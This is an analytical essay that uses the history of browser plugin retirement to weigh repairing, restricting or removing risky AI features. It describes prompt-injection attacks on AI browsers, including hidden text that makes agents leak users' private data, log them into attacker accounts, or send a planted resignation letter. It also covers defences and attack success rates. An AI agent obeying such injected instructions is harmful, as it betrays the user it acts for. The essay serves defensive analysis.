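# Lessons from retiring browser plugins for withdrawing risky capabilities from AI products

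## What browser plugins were and what withdrawing an AI capability means

A browser plugin was a separately supplied program that a web browser loaded to display content it could not display itself, such as a video, a game or an animated chart. Plugins appeared in the mid-1990s and for years ran much of the animation, video and sound on web pages. They also gave attackers a reliable way to break into personal computers. Browser makers spent most of the 2010s removing them, and the last major plugin, Adobe's Flash Player, stopped running in January 2021.

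Companies that sell AI systems now face a similar decision. A feature that lets a chatbot open web pages or act inside a user's accounts may prove risky only after release, when people already depend on it. The company can keep the feature and fix its flaws one at a time, or it can withdraw some or all of it. Browser makers tried fixes for years before they withdrew support for plugins. How well their experience applies to AI products depends on what plugins were, why fixing them did not work, and whether AI products share those traits.

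### How a plugin worked

Plugins began with PDF files. Adobe wanted its documents to open inside Netscape Navigator, a leading browser of the time, and two of its engineers reverse-engineered the browser to show that this was possible. Netscape was ready to add the PDF feature as it was, but one of the engineers, Allan Padgett, proposed a more general interface that would let any outside company add a new file type to the browser. Netscape built it for Navigator 2.0 in 1995 as the Netscape Plugin Application Programming Interface (NPAPI), and other browsers adopted it.

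A plugin sat on the user's disk and registered the content types it could handle. A content type is a short label, such as "audio/mp3", for a kind of data. When a web page contained an element naming a type the browser could not handle, the browser loaded the matching plugin, set aside a rectangle of the page and streamed the data to the plugin. The plugin did the rest, decoding the file, drawing the picture and playing the sound. Scripts on the page could also call the plugin's functions directly. *NPAPI Plugins*, Google's 2009 guide for developers, shows how to do this in a few lines of code. If nothing on the computer matched the type, Netscape's browser offered to search the company's website for a plugin that did, according to Linux Journal's *Netscape Plug-Ins*.

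The author of a web page, who could be anyone, decided which plugin ran and what data it received. The plugin was native code, compiled for the computer's processor, and ran with all the user's permissions. Browsers can confine code in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections it can reach. Google warned developers that Chrome did not sandbox NPAPI plugins, and that an attacker who found a flaw in one might use it to install malicious software. This could happen just from visiting a malicious page.

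Browser makers could contain part of the damage. Chromium's *Plugin Architecture*, a design document from the open-source project behind Google Chrome, describes plugins as a major source of instability and explains that Chromium's engineers could not control their access to the operating system because third parties wrote the code. The engineers moved each plugin into its own process. This separated faulty plugins from the part of the browser that draws pages and made it practical to sandbox that part, but the plugins kept their access to the operating system.

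### The main plugins and their dates

Four names recur in the history, and they did not all work in the same way.

ActiveX was Microsoft's alternative to NPAPI. A web page could name a component, called a control, and Internet Explorer would download and install it with little or no action by the user. Microsoft's main protection was a digital signature that identified the developer. A signed control ran with full permissions, so a developer's careless mistake could do as much harm as deliberately malicious code.

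A Java applet was a small program that arrived from a web server and ran in a sandbox inside a Java plugin. Race (2025) recalls in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that an applet could not access local files without the user's permission and could open network connections only to the server it came from. The plugin itself was still native code, though, and users had to keep it up to date.

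Flash played animations, games and video. Silverlight, a later Microsoft plugin, did similar work, mostly for video and business applications.

In outline, the chronology runs as follows.

- 1995–1996: Netscape introduces NPAPI. Microsoft introduces ActiveX, Java applets ship with the first Java development kit, and the software company Macromedia launches Flash.
- 2005: Adobe acquires Flash, a date that MacRumors' *Adobe Flash is Officially Dead After 25 Years* (2021) gives in its short history of the product.
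- 2010: Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs publishes a memo on why the company will not allow Flash on its mobile devices.
- September 2013: Google announces that Chrome will phase out NPAPI. It finishes two years later.
- March 2017: Mozilla's Firefox drops every NPAPI plugin except Flash.
- July 2017: Adobe announces that it will retire Flash at the end of 2020. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla plan to ask users' permission first, then switch Flash off by default, then remove it, according to Reisinger (2017), in *How Web App Developers Are Responding to Flash End-of-Life Deadline*.
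- 31 December 2020: Adobe stops supporting Flash Player. On 12 January 2021 it blocks Flash content from running in the player at all.

Removing applet support from Java itself took even longer. Browsers had already begun to drop applets when Java's developers deprecated the applet interface in 2017, which meant it still worked but carried a warning that it would be removed. OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024), the formal proposal to delete it, took effect only with the Java release of March 2026.

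### Why plugins spread and why repair failed

Plugins spread because the early web could do so little without them. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), the post that announced the end of NPAPI plugins, acknowledges that they first brought video and audio to a mass audience. The plugins that Chrome users launched most often that year included Silverlight, Java, the Unity games engine, Google Earth, and tools for video calls on Google Talk and Facebook. Businesses built internal applications on Java applets. Banks and government offices in South Korea required ActiveX for years, which tied their customers to Internet Explorer. These users wanted to do things like play a game or reach their bank, and had not chosen to take a security risk.

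Suppliers usually responded to a flaw in a plugin by fixing the code and issuing a new version, often quickly. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs over five years, grouping those fixed by the same new version. It used records from 8.4 million computers running Symantec's security software. For Flash, the median delay between the public disclosure of a flaw and the start of patching was zero days, which means Adobe typically had a fix ready when the flaw became public.

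Getting the fix onto people's machines was much harder. Flash patches took a median of 247 days to reach half of the vulnerable installations, while Chrome, which updated itself automatically, took 15. The Flash figure is, if anything, too low, because only 59% of the Flash groups reached the halfway mark during the study, and only 5% reached 90%. Some error runs in the other direction, because the data include forgotten copies that nobody opened and do not show when a user uninstalled a program. But those problems affect the Chrome figure too, and they seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

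Java was no better, with only 5.5% of Java-enabled browsers running the current version of the plugin in March 2013, according to the security firm Websense in ADTmag's *Study* (2013).

These numbers could support a case for automatic updates, and Adobe introduced silent updates for Flash during the period that Nappa and colleagues studied. But automatic updates alone would have left two other problems unsolved.

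One was the number of suppliers. Besides Flash Player itself, Adobe Reader had its own copy of the Flash code for playing animations inside PDF files, and so did Adobe Air, a system for running web applications on the desktop. *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching* (Dumitraș, 2015) follows a 2011 flaw through two of these products. Patching of Flash Player began three days after disclosure. Patching of Reader began after nine days and took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines. A user who had updated Flash Player might reasonably have thought the problem was solved, but an attacker could still reach the old code by sending a PDF. Printer drivers added to the problem because they often installed an outdated version of Reader so that the customer could open the manual. By one estimate that Nappa and colleagues cite, a typical Windows user had to deal with 14 separate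 update mechanisms to keep a computer fully patched.

Across 54 vulnerabilities in the study whose exploit (a working method of attack) had a known date, the median share of machines still vulnerable when the exploit appeared was 86%. Dumitraș calls this a measure of attackers' opportunity, since antivirus software or other defences may have stopped many of the attacks.

The other problem was the age and design of the code. Delivering patches faster would have shortened the life of each flaw without reducing the supply of new ones. Google described NPAPI's 1990s architecture as a leading cause of crashes, security incidents and complexity in Chrome. It had tried to fix the interface with a successor called Pepper, which made it easier to run plugins in a separate process, but it eventually dropped Pepper too. Two decades after its launch, Flash still accounted for six of the ten vulnerabilities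 that exploit kits used most in 2016, according to an analysis by the security firm Recorded Future, reported by Krebs on Security (2017). Exploit kits are packages of ready-made attacks that criminals plant on websites, so the ranking reflects which flaws attackers still found useful after all that patching.

### AI browsers and the return of old flaws

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it fetch a page, read a file, fill in a form or send a request. Several companies now sell browsers with a built-in agent. When the user asks for a summary of a page or a reply to a message, the agent reads whatever it needs, and some of that material comes from strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or document and the agent follows them against its user's interest.

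*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes working attacks on several of these products. In the mildest, text in a web page or PDF led the agent to give the user false information. Another page caused the agent to sign the user into an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then type something private. The most serious attacks stole data. An agent could fetch personal information from a site where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker as part of a web address. On Instagram, the attacker needed to send only one direct message. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets of conversation and passed them on.

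Trail of Bits breaks these attacks down into four movements of data: untrusted text enters the conversation between user and agent, private data enters it from the user's accounts, data from the conversation goes back into those accounts, and data from the conversation goes out to the wider internet. Each movement has legitimate uses, and a useful agent needs most of the four. Theft becomes possible when one agent can take instructions from a stranger, read private data and send it out.

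The company's researchers had seen the pattern before in two older attacks on websites. In cross-site scripting, a site fails to separate text supplied by strangers from its own code, so the text runs as a program. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request to a different site, and the browser automatically attaches the user's login. Prompt injection repeats the first flaw with instructions in plain language. The agents repeated the second flaw because they reused the user's login cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in.

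The study does not name the products because the affected vendors declined to take part in coordinated disclosure. Its demonstrations establish that the weakness exists in more than one product, but it does not measure success rates or show how often real attackers use the weakness.

AI agents resemble plugins fairly closely. In both cases, a stranger's content reaches a powerful component that acts with the user's authority. A plugin could reach the files and programs on the computer, and an agent can reach the user's accounts. Some of the reasons that repairing plugins failed also apply to agents. As with plugins, patching depends on several suppliers, and Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. The underlying weakness also looks hard to patch, since language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions.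 The researchers could usually get around the products' guardrails, because even a narrow tool can send information out, for example in a search query.

But Trail of Bits recommends restricting agents rather than removing them. It would extend to them the same-origin policy, the rule that stops a script from one website from reading data that belongs to another. Browser makers have used both approaches. They removed plugins, but they kept JavaScript, the language of ordinary web pages, which also runs strangers' code on the user's machine, and limited what that code could reach. Whether a given AI capability should be withdrawn like Flash or kept within limits like JavaScript depends largely on whether anyone can build limits that work.

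### Repair, restriction, removal and rollback

A capability is something that users, or programs acting for them, can do with a product. Withdrawing a capability means deliberately reducing it in any way after its release. If the maker of an AI browser learns that hidden text can make the browser's agent send a user's private data to a stranger, the maker can respond in four ways.

| Response | Meaning | Example from browsers | Example from the AI browser |
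|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Fixing the flaw and leaving the capability in place | Adobe issues a corrected Flash Player | The maker blocks the leak, and the agent can still do all its former tasks |
| Restriction | Keeping the capability for some users, uses or settings only | Safari runs Flash only on sites that the user approves | The agent can open web pages, but without the user's logins |
| Removal | Ending the capability for everyone | Chrome stops loading NPAPI plugins | The maker deletes every tool that can send a web request |
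| Rollback | Returning the product to an earlier version | A user reinstalls an older Flash Player | The maker reissues the last version from before the agent had those tools |

Restricting a capability and removing it both count as withdrawing it. Repairing it does not, because nobody loses a legitimate use. Rolling back to an older version withdraws everything the newer version added, which may be more than the company intended.

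In practice, it is easy to confuse a repair with a restriction. As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits proposes running the agent's tools in an isolated browser with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. An engineer might well call that a fix, but by the definitions above it is a restriction. Trail of Bits acknowledges that it removes much of the convenience for a customer who bought the product to deal with accounts already open in the browser. The extended same-origin policy is also a restriction. Under it, an agent that has read material from one website may send requests only to that website, and an agent that has read from several may send none. This would stop most of the thefts described above, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then placing an order.

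A true repair would leave such tasks possible. The nearest candidate in the study is CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. It uses one language model to plan the work, which receives only the user's request, and another to read the untrusted pages, which has no tools. Each piece of data carries labels recording where it came from and who may receive it, and ordinary software checks these labels before any action. If hidden text contains an instruction to email a confidential document to an outsider, the software blocks the email. CaMeL was still at the research stage when Trail of Bits described it, so a company with a leaking product could not simply have installed it.

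Rolling back software also restores the flaws in the old version. Nappa and colleagues noted that a patched computer becomes vulnerable again as soon as someone installs an earlier version of the program. An AI browser rolled back by a month loses its new tools and may also lose a month of security patches.

### Where an AI model differs from a plugin

The comparison is weakest in three places.

A plugin was a separate piece of code, so deleting it ended everything it could do and left the rest of the browser intact. A language model's abilities are stored together in one large set of learned numbers, its parameters, and nobody can delete the part that obeys hidden instructions as though it were a file. The ability to follow written instructions also makes the agent useful. A company can remove the tools around a model quite cleanly, much as browser makers removed plugins, but removing an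 ability from the model itself may damage others that the company wanted to keep.

When a model runs on its maker's own servers, the maker can change it or switch it off for every user at once, without waiting 247 days for half of them to install an update. This makes both withdrawal and repair much easier. One of the main arguments for removing plugins is therefore weaker for AI, because an AI company can keep fixing a product in circumstances where Adobe could not. AI browsers get only part of this advantage, since the model may run on a server while the browser itself runs on the user's computer and goes out of date like any other program.

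Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies. Old plugins also stayed on people's disks, but they needed a browser that would load them, so the remaining copies were mostly harmless once browsers stopped doing so. A downloaded model has no such dependence, so anyone with the file and a suitable computer can keep running it, whatever its maker later decides.

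## Deciding whether to repair, restrict or remove

A company that still controls its product can compare its options by estimating, for each one, the harm that remains after the change, the value of the use that people lose, and the cost of making the change. It then adds the three and picks the option with the smallest total. The options include doing nothing and a rollback.

### A worked example

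A hypothetical product has 10 million users, and one of its features causes harm averaging $1 per user per year, or $10 million in total. Only 2% of users value the feature, but it is worth $20 a year to each of those 200,000 people, or $4 million in total.

| Option | Harm that remains | Use lost | Cost of the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10m | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Repair: halves the harm | $5m | $0 | $3m | $8m |
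| Restriction: cuts harm by 80%, loses a fifth of the use | $2m | $0.8m | $1m | $3.8m |
| Removal: cuts harm by 95%, replacement serves 70% of the use | $0.5m | $1.2m | $2m | $3.7m |
| Removal: cuts harm by 95%, replacement serves 30% of the use | $0.5m | $2.8m | $2m | $5.3m |

Removal comes out slightly ahead of restriction with the better replacement and far behind it with the worse one. The two options break even when the replacement serves 67.5% of the use, so a company with only a rough idea of how good its replacement is cannot yet tell which option to choose.

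Repair does badly here because it leaves half the harm in place. A repair at the same price would have to eliminate more than 93% of the harm to beat removal. Combining repair with restriction does not help either. If restriction cut 80% of the harm left after the repair, the total cost would be $5.8 million, and the $3 million repair would prevent only $1 million more harm than restriction alone.

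The table covers a single year. If the company pays for the change once but the harm and lost use recur each year, restriction costs $9.4 million over three years and removal costs $7.1 million. Over that period, removal would cost the least even if the replacement served only 51% of the use. Repair would cost $18 million even if one repair were enough, which it never was for Flash.

A total like this doesn't show how the losses are distributed. All 10 million users are exposed to the harm, but only 200,000 people would lose a feature they use, and some of them may have no other way to do what it did. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are, since harm of $1 per user could mean a small nuisance for everyone or a $10,000 loss for one user in 10,000. A company might reasonably give extra weight to the people with no alternative or to those with the largest losses.

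Google considers similar quantities when deciding whether to remove features from Chrome, though it does not add them up. According to Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome*, the company avoids removal where it can, but will remove a feature if, for example, very few people use it and better alternatives exist, or if changes elsewhere have made it a severe security risk. Both reasons applied to XSLT, an old language for reformatting documents that Google decided to drop. Conditions like these are easier to apply than a full estimate, but they give little guidance on a feature that is both popular and dangerous, as Flash was.

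### Measuring the benefit and risk of 74 browser standards

Real estimates of benefit and risk are hard to get. In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) tried to measure both for features built into the browser itself. They studied the Web API, the functions that let JavaScript on a page do things like draw 3D graphics or read the battery level. They found 1,392 of these functions in one version of Firefox and grouped them into 74 standards of related functions.

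To measure the benefit of each web standard, the researchers switched off one at a time and looked at which websites stopped working. They replaced each function with a dummy object that accepted any command and returned itself, so scripts that called it could usually carry on. Deleting the function would have crashed those scripts and made it look more necessary than it was.

For each standard, the researchers took the 10,000 most popular websites and randomly picked up to 40 that used it. Two undergraduates independently tested each site. They spent a minute in an ordinary browser doing as much as possible, such as reading articles or adding goods to a shopping basket, then tried to do the same things with the standard switched off. They scored a site 1 if they noticed no difference, 2 if it behaved differently but they could still finish the tasks, and 3 if they could not. Only a 3 counted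 as broken. The testers agreed about 97% of the time, over more than 500 hours of work. The researchers then multiplied each standard's breakage rate by how common the standard was to estimate how much of the web needed it.

Security cost was harder to measure, because nobody can count flaws that nobody has found. Snyder and colleagues used three substitutes:

- **Known vulnerabilities.** They went through 1,554 Firefox entries from 2010 onwards in the CVE database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and traced 175 of them to 39 of the standards.
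- **Published attacks.** They searched five years of academic security research and found 20 papers whose attacks relied on 23 of the standards.
- **Amount of code.** They counted the lines of code that Firefox contained only to support each standard, on the theory that more code tends to contain more mistakes.

Testers noticed no difference when the researchers switched off more than 60% of the standards. The standards varied widely in usefulness and risk. Fewer than 1% of sites needed WebGL, which draws 3D graphics, yet it had accounted for 22 serious vulnerabilities. At the other extreme, 89% of sites needed a standard for basic changes to a page, and Firefox had only 225 lines of code devoted to it.

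The researchers then drew up two lists of standards to block and tried them on 330 sites.

| | Conservative list | Aggressive list |
|---|---|---|
| Standards blocked | 15 | 45 or 42 (the paper gives both) |
| Share of past vulnerabilities in the blocked standards | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| Share of the standards' own code blocked | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| Popular sites broken | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Less popular sites broken | 3.9% | 11.6% |

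On popular sites, the conservative list covered about seven percentage points of past vulnerabilities for each percentage point of sites it broke. Moving to the aggressive list covered only a little over two more for each additional point of sites broken. Both lists broke far fewer sites than NoScript, a browser extension that by default blocks all JavaScript from unfamiliar sites, which broke more than 40% of the sites in the same test.

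Exceptions for particular sites restored much of the functionality that the aggressive list removed. YouTube worked again after the researchers restored three standards, Google Drive after two and Google Maps after one. Finding the right standards took trial and error that most users would not attempt, so the paper suggests that experts maintain shared lists. The aggressive list was meant for people who would accept broken sites in return for more security. Apple later built Lockdown Mode for the same group.

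Blocking code that contained 52% of past flaws does not necessarily cut successful attacks by 52%, since an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. A count of known flaws also depends on where people have looked and what they classify as a flaw. Mozilla removed the function that reads the battery level even though it had no recorded vulnerabilities. Several papers had shown how websites could use it to track people. A standard for precise timing had one recorded vulnerability, but seven papers had described ways to use it to get around the browser's isolation of one site from another.

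The benefit scores have a related weakness, because the testers did not log in to any site or try video calls. Switching off WebRTC, the standard browsers use for video calls, therefore appeared to break nothing. The method would also miss much of the value in the invented example above, where a small group cares a lot about a feature that everyone else ignores.

Broken websites and past vulnerabilities are measured in different units, so even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much breakage a given reduction in risk is worth. The study is therefore more useful for identifying candidates for withdrawal than for deciding what to do with them. WebGL, for example, was a strong candidate on these numbers, but browsers still support it.

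### Click-to-play and sandboxed Flash

Before removing plugins, browser makers tried to make them safer, mainly through sandboxing and click-to-play. *"Click To Play" Arrives In Firefox* (Sobrier, 2012), written for the security company Zscaler, covers both methods.

With click-to-play, the browser showed a blank box in place of the plugin's content and ran the plugin only if the user clicked the box. This stopped a malicious page from starting a plugin without the user's knowledge. Krebs on Security (2013) recommended click-to-play as a simple defence at a time when most sites used Flash and few people could do without it. Chrome, Firefox and Opera all had the feature by then.

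Click-to-play was a mild restriction, since users who wanted the content lost only a moment, but it did not prevent all the harm. Firefox at first imposed it only on plugin versions that Mozilla knew to be vulnerable. Zscaler pointed out that this gave no protection against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and that attackers had recently used such flaws in both Java and Flash. In December 2013 Firefox began to block Java from running automatically but continued to exempt Flash, according to Internet News' *Firefox 26 Is Just the Beginning for Click-to-Play* (2013). The exemption spared users many clicks but left the most widely used plugin running by default.

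Click-to-play also relied on users to judge which sites were safe. Mozilla's help page *Why do I have to click to activate plugins?* suggested that people might feel comfortable activating a plugin on a site they trusted, such as one for work or school. But attackers also break into legitimate sites and plant malicious code that visitors can't see. Once the user clicked, the plugin ran with all its usual powers.

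Sandboxing limited the damage an attack could do after the user clicked. Google used its Pepper interface to run Flash inside a sandbox in Chrome, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in Flash usually needed another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. This made attacks harder, but the flaws in Flash remained, and attackers could still use each one as a first step. Java and Silverlight never moved to Pepper, so this sandbox didn't protect their users.

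Both measures probably prevented a lot of attacks, and they were worth having while so many sites still needed plugins. As websites moved to video and animation that browsers could play themselves, removing plugins would have disrupted less and less use. The remaining risk and the expense of maintaining the defences fell much less, so removal eventually became the better option.

### Why prompt injection has no complete repair

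For AI agents, the hardest thing to estimate is how much harm would remain after a repair. Prompt injection currently has no complete repair, and there are good reasons to doubt that better training alone will produce one.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with an older attack that programmers did learn to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

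A language model has no comparable place to put a barrier, because it receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from it. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to screen job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden line that tells the model to approve it. Developers can make this attack harder by labelling the CV as outside material or training the model to ignore such lines, but neither method creates a firm boundary inside the model. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the centre, thinks the flaw may never be fully mitigated.

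Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this reasoning into a proof. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion whether the token came from the developer or from a stranger. The proof asks how well any method could work out the source from the numbers alone. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

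error = ½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are, from 0 if they are identically distributed to 1 if they never overlap. If D were 0.98, for instance, the best possible method would still be wrong 1% of the time. For individual tokens some overlap is certain, because developers and strangers both use words like "you" and "write". Deeper inside the model, where the numbers also reflect position and context, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.

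The rest of the argument is that a stranger's text feeds into the same calculation that decides whether to use a tool, and that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways to reword or encode an attack. A model of this kind therefore cannot guarantee by itself that hidden text will never improperly affect its decisions.

This result is about guarantees and does not show that attacks must succeed often, since a model that failed once in a billion attempts would still satisfy the theorem. The proof also does not apply when something outside the model enforces the separation, such as an ordinary program that decides whether each tool request may go ahead. CaMeL is a design of this type. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) lists others, including Fides, which tracks how confidential and trustworthy each piece of data is, and AgentSpec, which enforces rules on an agent's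 behaviour as it runs.

Separating instructions from data might not be enough even if it worked perfectly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should pay only if the statement is true, but it may have no way to check. If it ignores every such statement, it will also ignore genuine approvals, so a defence that strict amounts to restricting the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises a similar concern that false data could corrupt the details of an action even when the agent obeys no outside instructions.

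Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming an authority that the user had not given. Two of Meta's detection programs, which look for typical injection phrases, did about as well as guessing. In another test, the user asked only for a summary, but the email falsely claimed that company policy allowed the assistant to send a reply. An ordinary Llama model sent a reply 54% of the time, while a version trained to resist prompt injection sent one 88% of the time. The training seems to have made this problem worse.

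A fixed set of attacks against one email assistant worked less than 1% of the time. When researchers let an automated attacker revise its emails to exploit the context, the rate rose to 96.7%. A low score on a fixed test may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

Researchers were still breaking real products in the summer of 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four teams had done so within ten days, using different methods.

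### The case for continued repair

Many companies have kept repairing anyway, with better results than the theory might suggest. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find weaknesses in the Atlas browser's agent by attacking it. The model proposes a malicious message, receives a simulated copy of the agent's response, and revises the message several times before producing a final version. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

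OpenAI trained its Atlas agent against new attacks and gave the updated version to all Atlas users, which Adobe could not do as easily with Flash. OpenAI can also see things that outside attackers cannot, such as the agent's private reasoning, so it may find attacks before they do. Still, the company compares prompt injection to online scams and concedes that a full solution is unlikely.

Anthropic's published figures show how much repair can achieve. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a browser agent, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Attackers failed against its successor, Opus 5, in all 129 browser test scenarios, The Decoder reported. On a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between the two models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's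 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures and concludes that prevention is impossible in general but is getting much better in specific cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports a further improvement on the Gray Swan benchmark.

A reduction of about 98%, from 31.5% to 0.5%, could change the decision. If harm fell by the same proportion in the invented example, repair would leave only $0.16 million of harm and cost about $3.2 million in total, less than restriction or removal. A company would be wrong to dismiss repair because of what happened with Flash.

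It is doubtful that harm would fall that much, though, because attackers can easily try again. In tests that Anthropic published in February 2026, which VentureBeat also reported, 57.1% of attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Later models are clearly more resistant, but wide use also increases the number of successful attacks. Opus 5 fell for 0.2% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. If that rate held outside the laboratory, a hidden instruction that reached a million agents would succeed about 2,000 times.

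Products also differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. On the same benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Opus 5. A company that builds on someone else's model should use the figure for that model and check how the tests were done. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, warns that studies of defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. It finds that the defences reduce the risk but do not solve the problem.

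More repair work does not always make a product safer. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small variations, so a company that measures its progress by counting the attacks it has found could badly overestimate it.

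The value of repair depends heavily on what the agent can do when it fails. A failure rate of 0.2% may be acceptable in a tool that summarises public web pages, where a failure usually means a bad summary, but it is much harder to accept in an agent that can transfer money. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to check its requests for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. The confirmation step resembles click-to-play but gives users more information, because they can inspect the action itself instead of guessing whether a website is safe.

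David C recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement or the user's. For example, he endorses a proposal that a model reading material from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then transfer money, however persuasive the email was. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such measures, it might not be a good use for a language model.

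## Choosing which part of an AI system to change

Google could end support for NPAPI plugins in Chrome by deleting the code that loaded them, but an AI product has no single piece of code to delete. If an assistant leaks private files, the company can change the model, cut the assistant's access to the files or close the routes by which data leaves. The choice determines which other tasks customers can no longer do with the assistant.

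Some harms don't depend on a connection. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about viruses, the harm lies in the answer itself, which the model produced from what it learned in training. The company has to block such answers, limit who can ask for them or change the model.

The table below gives a rough comparison of the places where a company can act.

| Place to act | Making or undoing the change | What remains | Harmless use at risk |
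|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and network connections | Fast, often a setting on the company's servers | The model's abilities and any connection still open | Every task that needs the connection |
| Interface | Fast, a software update | Other ways for data to leave | Whatever the function displayed |
| Classifiers | Fast to adjust, slower to build | The ability, for requests that the classifier misses | Legitimate work that resembles misuse |
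| Access | Fast to revoke, slower to grant | The full ability, for approved users | Work by people who can't get approval |
| Trained refusals | More training | The underlying knowledge | Innocent questions on the same subject |
| Unlearning | More training | Often much of the knowledge | Neighbouring subjects |
| Filtered training data | A new model | Whatever the filter missed | Neighbouring subjects |

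### Tools and network connections

Cutting off a tool is the closest match to what browser makers did with plugins. An example is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits most of the product's connections to the outside world. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Like Apple's feature of the same name, it is for the few people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI tells most users that they don't need it.

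The company's help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes.

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary replies |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
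| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Code that ChatGPT writes there cannot use the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Off where live access or changes to outside data would conflict with the protections |

Users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode targets the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves the system. Hidden instructions and private data can still reach the model, but the setting closes most of the routes out. Ordinary browsing, for example, can carry data out in a web address. In Lockdown Mode, pages load from OpenAI's own store, so no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls.

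OpenAI calls this restriction deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces it the same way every time, whatever the model outputs. If the model tries to follow a hidden instruction to open an attacker's web page, it fails because it has no live connection. OpenAI turned some features off completely because it could not give an equally strong guarantee with them on.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, approves of the design for this reason, since an attacker could also fool an AI system that judged each request. He thinks the route by which data leaves is the easiest part of the problem to restrict without making the product much less useful. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief. That seems right, and OpenAI nearly concedes it. It now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features whose dangers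 the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and plans to remove each label once security has improved enough.

OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. Data could still get out through apps that remain connected, combinations of features that nobody foresaw, or new techniques. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which has its own controls.

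The apps matter most in workplaces, where Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them and administrators choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises administrators to be more careful with actions that change something than with actions that only read. Reading a calendar exposes private data to the model, but posting a comment might put that data where an outsider can see it. An administrator who allows many such actions could bring back much of the risk that Lockdown Mode removed.

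Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat from a menu. This makes it easier to try but, as with click-to-play, leaves them to judge which pages are safe. Workplace administrators can enforce it more firmly by assigning staff to a Lockdown Mode role, which overrides other roles that would allow the functions it blocks.

Lockdown Mode prevents a lot of harmless use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful. It is a restriction by the definitions used earlier, and it would be hard to justify as a removal imposed on all ChatGPT users. As an option, it takes nothing away from people who leave it off, but it doesn't protect them either.

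### Functions that display content

Developers can make a smaller cut in the interface, the part of the product that shows the model's output to the user. GitHub made two such cuts in Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, after researchers reported that displaying images could leak private data.

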